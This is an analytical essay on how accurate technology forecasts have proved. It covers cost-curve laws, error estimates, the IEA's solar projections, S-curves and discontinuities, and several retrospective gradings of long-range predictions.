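Digitopoly argues that forecasters make both errors because they pay attention to the technology and ignore the economy around it. Engineers forget obstacles such as purchasing rules and staff training, so they expect results too soon. They also fail to foresee what thousands of firms will do with the technology once those obstacles are gone. For example, when people began sharing compressed music files over the internet, the music industry had no good way to license the songs or collect payment. About two decades later, streaming services had changed how people found and paid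 for music.

The pattern would also appear if people expected linear growth but actual growth compounded. Suppose a forecaster expects a product to gain 10 million users a year, but it starts with 1 million and doubles every year. After three years it has 8 million users instead of 30 million, and after eight years it has 256 million instead of 80 million.

These are explanations of why the law might hold, and Digitopoly supports its own with examples rather than a count of forecasts. Amara's version is also hard to test because it does not define the short run or the long run. Its supporters can call any disappointment a short-run effect and say the long run has not yet arrived. They also tend to illustrate it with technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the internet. A proper test would compare short-range and long-range forecasts of the same technologies, including those that failed.

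The forecasts in this section give the law little support as a general rule. The RAND space panel correctly expected an early Moon landing but greatly overestimated progress in space over the next few decades. Strauss and the early fusion researchers were also too optimistic about the long run. But the RAND study's population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, roughly a billion too few.

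## Forecasts made by extending a measured trend

RAND's panels relied on experts' judgement of when each event would happen. Forecasters who have measurements can instead use trend extrapolation, which extends the past curve of a quantity such as cost or speed. They can't use it for a machine that nobody has built, because it has no past curve. For technologies already on sale, researchers can test the method by "hindcasting", which means making a forecast from only the data available in an earlier year and comparing it with what happened. This lets them grade thousands of forecasts at once.

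### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name Moore's law for a more general rule, that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated the rate of improvement, r, at 0.50 for transistors, 0.10 for solar panels and 0.02 for American milk. The cost of these products fell by about 39%, 10% and 2% a year, respectively.

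Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying the cost of airplanes, proposed that cost depends on how many units people have made so far:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, whether it takes one year or ten.

The laws have different implications for a government deciding whether to subsidize a technology. Under Moore's law its cost will fall anyway, but under Wright's law it falls faster if people buy more. Past data rarely show which law is right because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out, both laws hold if cost falls at a steady rate r and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, with w = r/g.

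*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that the cost of electric vehicle batteries, for example, falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production has grown by about 60% a year. At that rate, cumulative production doubles about every 18 months and the cost falls by about 20% a year, as Moore's law would also predict. The two laws' predictions differ only when growth slows. If factories made the same number of batteries every year, each doubling would take longer than the last, so Wright's law would predict smaller and smaller yearly cost reductions, while Moore's law would still predict 20% a year.

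Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two laws and four others in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They used earlier data to forecast later costs for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which is consistent with Sahal's explanation. A formula that combined the two laws matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit chance variations in the past data that did not recur.

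*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) found that when one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar error in the same direction. Agreement between the two laws is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

These tests also leave out many technologies that disappointed people. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of published costs and production figures, which few technologies that failed early would have had. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They had the full record to judge from, but a forecaster at the time would have had only the early years. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that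 the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. The good results therefore apply to a minority of technologies, and a forecaster needs some reason to think a new technology belongs to that minority.

### How large the error is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how far such a forecast is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

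log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock might be a shortage of some raw material that raises the price. In this model the price does not drift back to its old trend line afterwards, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds the average change for each year ahead. Two errors then build up. New shocks accumulate, and the average change may itself be wrong because it comes from a limited number of past years. Together they give

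expected squared error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes. (When m is small, the result also has to be multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3).) Take a ten-year forecast based on 30 years of data, with K = 0.15, which is about right for solar panels:

- τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/30 ≈ 13.3
- The expected squared error is 0.15² × 13.3 ≈ 0.30, and its square root is about 0.55.
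- Converting back from logarithms, e^0.55 ≈ 1.7.

The actual cost will typically be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast. This range is still too narrow, because shocks are correlated and one bad year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond's formula for correlated shocks raises the factor to about 2.1 when it uses the parameter value that best matched the errors they observed.

Suppose a solar panel costs $1 today and its price has been falling by about 10% a year. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 37 cents in ten years. With the larger error, there is about a two-thirds chance that the price will then be between 18 and 77 cents, and about a 9% chance that it will be no lower than today. The forecaster can be fairly sure that the panel will get cheaper, but not how much cheaper.

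The formula also shows the danger of extending a short record a long way. For a forecast 20 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is about 33 with 30 years of data and 100 with only five years. This problem affects anyone extrapolating a new measure, such as METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. DNA sequencing had the fastest improvement in Farmer and Lafond's collection, at 57% a year, but its K was 0.83. By the simple formula, a five-year forecast based on its 12 recorded yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of about nine.

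The model was tested on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of costs. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the correlated version of the model predicted. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though few technologies had long enough records to test this.

### Experts compared with cost curves

To tell whether a typical error factor of two is good, we need to compare it with the error of another method. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested experts' forecasts for six energy technologies alongside forecasts from four statistical models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The experts had given ranges as well as best guesses, and the models used only data from before each forecast. The researchers compared both sets of forecasts with actual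 costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, which suggests that the experts were overconfident. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases.

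The six technologies are a small sample and are not independent. Governments across the world were promoting clean energy during those years, so a single change in policy could have pushed several costs below their forecasts. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. Experts are often the only source of forecasts for a new technology with no record to extend.

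Experts have greatly overestimated some future costs and underestimated others. The battery paper describes a database of about 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to a battery price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

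### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has become the standard example of forecasters who ignored a trend. Its annual World Energy Outlook presents scenarios for the world's energy supply. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) reports that the outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected between 1 and 5 gigawatts of new solar power for 2015, when the actual figure was 50. Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but others describe the same pattern. According to WRI, an environmental research organization, the agency expected in 2012 that solar panels would generate 550 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, a level they passed by 2018.

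The errors came from repeatedly assuming that annual installations would stay about the same, even as the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that plots the agency's projections against actual installations.

Climate modellers also underestimated the fall in solar costs. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, by nine teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual decline was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually cost about $20.

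The IEA's defence is that it was not forecasting. Its main scenario describes what would happen under policies that governments have adopted or announced, and in its 2025 outlook the agency stresses that none of its scenarios "should be regarded as a forecast" (quoted in Evans and Nam, 2025, *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*). This distinction is reasonable. In 2008, China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar capacity for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. A scenario based on the first target could have described the policy at the time accurately and still have been far too low.

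The defence doesn't cover the agency's five-year outlooks, which it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief found in 2016 that these had consistently underestimated renewable energy too. They showed growth dropping in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate. Greenpeace's own projections were also too low, according to a guest article in Carbon Brief, so hostility to solar power is not a good explanation for the underestimates. The agency did well on quantities that change slowly. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand between 1993 and 2022 were largely accurate.

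In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019), the IEA explained why it would not simply extend the trend in solar installations. It calculated that if annual installations kept growing by 27% a year from the 97 GW added in 2017, they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030. It thought this was far more than governments were planning, because the combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India would need only about 70 GW a year.

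The same curve gives about 656 GW for 2025. The agency counted 605 GW of additions that year, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, including 382 GW in China, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*. After eight years, the naive extrapolation was about 8% above the agency's count and 1% below SolarPower Europe's.

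The 27% curve may not stay accurate for the next five years. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the agency now forecasts about 3,600 GW of new solar power from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year, almost the same as in 2025, so the agency is again forecasting a flat line. This time others agree. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall in 2026. The technical consultancy DNV expects them to peak that year and then hold steady because grids in Europe and China have trouble absorbing the power, according to PV Tech's *DNV: Solar PV to become largest global contributor to electricity mix from 2031*. By 2030 the 27% curve and the flat line will differ by a factor of more than three, so at least one of them will be badly wrong.

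### Exponential curves and S-curves

Growth in the use of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve. It is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the technology approaches a ceiling, such as the number of households that could own one. In the simplest version,

growth rate = r × (1 − x/L)

where x is the current level and L is the ceiling. While x is a small fraction of L, the term in brackets is close to 1, and the ceiling has almost no effect. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and grow at nearly the same rate, doubling every year in the case with no ceiling.

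| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years the largest figure is only 7% above the smallest, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years the largest is eleven times the smallest. The early data show how fast a technology is growing but are very little help in predicting where that growth will stop.

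*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to human thought. He assumed that the trend would not soon reach a limit, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

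Adams got his dates by dividing history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the mechanical age ran from 1600 to 1900, the next phase would last about 17 years and the one after that about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Extending the mechanical age to 2000 moved the limit to about 2025. Both dates have passed. The calculation also depends on the unit of time, and Adams had no reason to prefer years to months. In months, the same 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60 months, so the next phase would last five years instead of 17.

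The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a better answer to the problem of ceilings. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The history of computer hardware supports this argument. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes the long exponential trends in computing as overlapping S-curves, each from a different innovation. But the fact that new technologies have taken over in the past does not guarantee that another will, and the argument works only for quantities that successive inventions keep improving.

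Kurzweil extended a trend in life expectancy in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He wrote that life expectancy had risen by a few days each year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks each year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by almost half a year each year. He predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. American life expectancy at birth rose by less than two years over the next decade. Much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. Once nearly all children survive, further gains have to come from keeping old people alive, which is a different medical problem.

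Extending a measured trend, even correctly, predicts only the quantity that was measured. Several forecasters of machine intelligence have extended the trend in computer speed until it matches an estimate for the human brain. This predicts when the hardware will be available, but not when the software will be.

An S-curve requires the forecaster to estimate a ceiling, so choosing one is not necessarily the more cautious option. In the mid-2000s the physicist Theodore Modis, who had long used S-curves for forecasting, fitted one to internet use in the United States and concluded that it would level off at about 72% of the population. It later reached about 92%. The growth he measured came mostly from people using computers at home or at work. Smartphones later gave many of the others a cheaper and easier way to get online, which the earlier data could not have shown. Modis was too pessimistic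 because he treated a temporary limit as permanent, the opposite error from that of Adams, who ignored limits and was too optimistic.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump ahead of a trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, including the size of ships, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten clear jumps of more than a century.

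Some of the ten came from building something far larger than its predecessors, such as the steamship Great Eastern in 1858 and the George Washington Bridge in 1931. Others came from using a new method for an old task. Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, a message crossed the Atlantic no faster than a ship. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives. A forecaster who extended the trend in explosives before the discovery of fission would have missed this increase.

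The researchers chose many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump, so finding ten jumps in fewer than 40 trends probably overstates how common jumps are. Some of the records covered centuries, so the chance of a jump in any given year was small. None of the ten was a sudden fall in price, which may help explain why Moore's and Wright's laws do fairly well, since researchers have tested them mainly on costs. Forecasts of record performance are probably more exposed to jumps than forecasts of average cost, because a single ship can break the record for size, but one cheap factory does not change the average price much until it supplies a large part of the market.

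### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law was partly a plan. The chip industry used it to schedule research and development, according to *The real cost of sequencing*. A company that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to aim for the same, and its equipment suppliers could prepare for that date. Like Bell with his telephone network, chipmakers could help their own forecast come true. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that outsiders can predict a technology by extending a trend.

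However, a target cannot explain the whole pattern. Firms can reach a target number of transistors only if physics and their budgets allow it, and the fusion researchers in the last section also had target dates but missed them. Many of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's collection, such as polystyrene, also became cheaper at a fairly steady rate, without a well-known law for producers to use as a target.

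## What happens when whole collections of old forecasts are graded

Researchers could test trend extrapolation on thousands of cases because both the forecasts and the outcomes were numbers. Most old forecasts are written in words, such as the claim that people will hibernate for months, so someone has to judge whether each one came true. Several graders have done this for every usable forecast in a book or a set of documents. Because they counted successes as well as failures, they could calculate a hit rate, which is impossible from a list of famous mistakes.

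| Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions made from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to fulfilment | Less than half |
| 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by 2000, published in 1967 | A good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| 310 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
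| 435 forecasts for ten or more years ahead, on technology and other subjects | The event happened close to the predicted year | 35% |
| 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 | A tested, fielded or commercially available system | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |
| Long-range predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein | Judged correct, leaving out unclear cases | 44%, 47% and 32% |
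| Several sets of predictions by Ray Kurzweil | Different for each grader | From 7% to 86% |

Many of these rates lie between a third and a half, but they don't all measure the same thing.

Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organization. He and Wiener called their 100 innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each one independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes a scale on which 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain mistake, and 5 ("What?") a prediction the judge could not imagine anyone making. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. The judges gave some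 of their best ratings to the spread of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

A forecast could pass even if half the judges thought it had not happened yet, because four scores of 1 and four of 3 average 2, which was enough to pass. But the overall result is probably about right. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts himself and tried to be strict. He found that 49 of the 100 innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25 were close.

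### Experts, methods and horizons

Wise, who graded American predictions made between 1890 and 1940, found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, came to a different view of expertise. He graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that all had poor records. He then looked for people with better ones, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, and concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply. But he chose the successful group from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. People with deep knowledge who forecast badly would not have come to mind. Wise's comparison is less prone to this bias because he graded experts and non-experts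 together.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested whether nine features of a forecast, including its method, time horizon and type of publication, affected its accuracy. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on data were the most accurate overall, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. Experts therefore seemed better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods better at predicting when.

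The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the impression that technology forecasts are usually too optimistic. But the comparison covers only technologies that eventually arrived, because calculating the error requires an arrival date. It therefore leaves out the largest optimistic errors, which are forecasts of technologies that never arrived.

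It is unclear whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, as reported by Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Carie Mullins, a member of Fye's team, then graded a new set of long-range forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. Only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology, but those did no worse, at 37%. The team used the same rule for success in both studies, so the difference must come from the forecasts they chose or from chance.

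Her results on method are also hard to interpret. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert judgement 16%, but the quantitative forecasts came from three documents, and nearly all the expert ones came from the RAND study of 1964. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people who used it. In 2012 the team had graded a larger collection. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts it at 1,055 verified forecasts, up from 310 in the first study. Even with that many, the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

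### How the rule for success changes the result

Fye, Mullins and their colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon (the time between the forecast and the predicted year) on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003, and one made in 1970 for 2000 had to come true between 1991 and 2009. If the event happened in 1985, the 1970 forecast failed, although most people would say that someone who expected it by 2000 had been right. If it happened in 2005, the forecast succeeded, although most people would say it had been wrong.

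Only about one in six of the RAND forecasts passed, far fewer than the experts' own stated uncertainty implied. They gave each event only an even chance of happening by the forecast date, and their dates for 90% confidence were typically 1.8 times as far away. Even a perfectly calibrated panel with that much uncertainty would have seen only about half the events fall within the 30% window, assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

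Kott and Perconti, who worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, used a much more generous rule. They took 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think tank report and a novel. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically advanced country, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. It did not matter how early the system had appeared or how many armies had it. Assessors could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti compare this with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, and conclude that such forecasts can be quite accurate. But much of the difference could come from the different grading rules.

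Kott and Perconti graded the forecasts in 2018, two years before the target date. They probably marked a few forecasts wrong too early, since a system could still have appeared in 2019. Grading early may also have helped the few forecasts that something would not exist, such as laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. Kott and Perconti also removed hedges like "it is possible" from some forecasts, so the grades don't show whether the original authors were overconfident.

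Vague wording lets graders disagree even when they use the same rule. The ten assessors were all senior Army scientists with doctorates, and eight of them graded the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would "operate unmanned". Six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. Mullins found that some of RAND's forecasts seemed to have come true before anyone made them. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The panel presumably meant something more advanced, but a grader has to guess what.

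Graders have scored Kurzweil's predictions very differently. According to an article Luu quotes, Kurzweil has made 147 predictions since the 1990s, of which 115 were correct and 12 were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Together these make up 86% of the total, the figure Kurzweil has claimed. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that the article cited and found that 7% were accurate.

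Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarizes two other gradings, both of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. Graders rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among the predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The sets of predictions differ, so differences in how strictly they were graded cannot explain the whole range from 7% to 86%.

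Two graders could even reach opposite verdicts on a single prediction, such as Kurzweil's claim in 2001 that within ten years "we will be adding more than a year every year" to human longevity. A grader who used American figures would mark it false. But it is unclear from the sentence whose longevity he meant, and life expectancy can jump by more than a year when a country recovers from a war or an epidemic. A very generous grader could find one such country and mark the prediction true.

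The generous verdict is poor because Kurzweil was writing about new medical technology, not recovery from disasters. Luu relies on Kurzweil's later explanation that he meant the years a living person has left. On that reading, people's remaining life expectancy would rise as they aged, which has plainly not happened. Kurzweil has since moved the date, and in 2016 he predicted the same thing for 2029, so a grader who allowed for delays could call the original prediction early instead of wrong.

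Forecasters who grade themselves have an obvious reason to interpret their forecasts generously. Hines reports that his and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate, and that Kurzweil rated 78% of his own as exactly right and only 3% as wrong. Outsiders usually find much lower accuracy rates. The self-graded forecasts may have been easier, but Hines was surprised by how much lower the score was when Albright's panel graded Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

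A computer program could at least apply the same standard to everyone. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, which human graders had already scored. The model found 10 of their 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. The test was small, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to the human ones. It therefore shows that a model can imitate those graders fairly well, but not that the model's scores or the graders' were right.

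### Hard forecasts and easy ones

Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which Caplan got mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very conservative ones himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, but he had predicted much stranger things, so we can't tell from their scores which of them knows more about the future.

Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to allow for difficulty when it graded Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Its staff searched about a third of the three authors' nonfiction for predictions and ignored their stories. They rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, reports these results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

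| | All predictions | Technology only | Difficulty of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov and Heinlein have fairly similar figures in the first column but not in the last. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books. Heinlein's successes included safe claims, such as that nobody would travel through time. The difficulty ratings have their own weakness, though, because the graders already knew what had happened. Knowing the outcome may make a correct prediction look obvious, or it may lead a grader to call the prediction prescient.

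The table also supports Wise's finding that people predict the effects of technology less well than the technology itself. The "technology only" column covers claims about what machines would be able to do. The other claims were about how technology would interact with the economy or culture, and their success rates were lower, at 32% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein.

These percentages leave out predictions that the graders found ambiguous or nearly right. Counting those predictions as wrong would lower the overall rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. Many predictions also had no date. Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so it could mark an author wrong for missing a deadline he never set.

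These hit rates all leave out the technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study and others like it. Suppose 60 of an army's 80 forecasts come true, but 200 important military technologies appear in the same period. The hit rate is 75%, but the forecasters foresaw only 30% of the important technologies.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

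Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45% of their innovations to arrive. They wrote that, for each one, somebody responsible could be found to argue that it had "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

The plainest reading is that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. The first line below gives their Brier score if they gave each one a 90% chance, which is 0.45. The other lines give the scores for lower probabilities.

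- 90% for each claim: 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45
- 65% for each claim: 0.45 × 0.1225 + 0.55 × 0.4225 ≈ 0.29
- 50% for each claim: 0.25
- 45% for each claim: 0.45 × 0.3025 + 0.55 × 0.2025 ≈ 0.248

With a probability of 90% on each forecast, Kahn and Wiener scored far worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time. The last line shows that knowing only the overall success rate would have improved a forecaster's score little. To score much better than 0.25, a forecaster had to know which innovations were more likely than others.

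Muehlhauser points out that it may be unfair to treat Kahn and Wiener as 90% sure of their forecasts, because agreeing that something has "a great likelihood" doesn't mean being 90% sure of it. If they had in mind a chance between 65% and 90%, they were still overconfident, but less severely. He also finds it hard to believe that anyone was 90% sure of some of the wilder forecasts, and their book says that it does not try to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

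He nevertheless prefers the harsher reading because of a second list in the book, which contains 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener describe these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 100 innovations on the main list were more likely than everything on the second list, each must have had a chance above 83%.

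This is good evidence, but it assumes that the probabilities of the two lists don't overlap. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, so some of the main 100 could have had a 70% chance. Even if all 100 had that chance, about 70 should have arrived, but only 45 did. They were overconfident on any reasonable reading, although it is uncertain by how much.

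### Muehlhauser's doubts and Karnofsky's reply

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts when it gave away money. By 2019 he had looked at several of these gradings and commissioned the one by Mullins, and he concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Three of his seven reasons are the familiar ones that old forecasts are often vague, rarely come with probabilities and usually have nothing to be compared with. The other four are:

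- Even a precise claim may be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that the graders found counted only those aged 15 and over.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises ever went back to check them.
- The studies were not designed to show what causes accuracy, so they cannot reliably tell us which methods work.
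- Old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now, in their subjects, their methods and the training of the forecasters.

A grader can discard vague claims, as Mullins did, although this leaves a less typical sample. But nobody can go back to 1967 and ask educated people how likely they thought each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was. Mullins instead compared the forecasts she graded with random guesses and found that every forecasting method did better. Muehlhauser does not find the comparison convincing. A random guess about human hibernation, for example, is hard to define because there is no agreed set of equally likely outcomes, as there is for a coin toss.

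Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, thought the record looked "fine". He chose the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for predicting the future, so their fame should not have inflated their hit rates. He found Asimov's results quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own long-range claims about AI.

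His best point is that overconfidence and ignorance are different faults. People who make interesting long-range predictions often get 40–50% of them right, but look foolish because they presented them as near certainties. Readers can correct for this by trusting such predictions less than the forecasters did. Someone who gave each item on Kahn and Wiener's list roughly even odds, rather than expecting 90% of them to come true, would have been about right on how many did.

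How good these results are still depends on how likely the predictions seemed at the time. Getting 44% right was impressive if well-informed people in 1964 would have given Asimov's predictions a 20% chance on average, but below expectations if they would have given them 60%. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark and that others might look at the same predictions and disagree with him. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), is slightly less favorable, concluding that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

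Karnofsky's conclusion is a reasonable reply to people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless. It does not refute Muehlhauser, who asked how accurate such forecasts tend to be and what makes them better. We can't determine either from a hit rate of about 45% on predictions of unknown difficulty.

### Whether forecasts about computing do better

In several of the gradings, forecasts about computing and information did better than others. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right. No other field had more than about half right.

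This result alone would not be very strong evidence. The 100 forecasts cover nine fields, an average of only about 11 per field. If every field had 11 forecasts, each with the same 45% chance of success, at least one field would still get nine or more right about one time in eight, and people would then look for a reason that field was special.

Kott and Perconti tested the same idea on different forecasts after reading Albright, which makes their result more convincing. The 38 forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of the 38 succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if both groups were equally predictable. If success requires a score above 0.5, the corresponding chance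 is about one in 30. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

The two groups overlap somewhat. Kott and Perconti's physical group includes munitions that find their own targets using sensors and computing. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets out of sight scored 0.75, not far below the 0.81 for command systems. The largest gap was between sensors, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets, at 0.50.

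Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because the trends were already visible in 1967. Computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years, and cheaper machines let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. A forecaster who expected this to continue could predict widespread business computing without foreseeing any particular invention, whereas someone forecasting human hibernation had no similar trend to extend.

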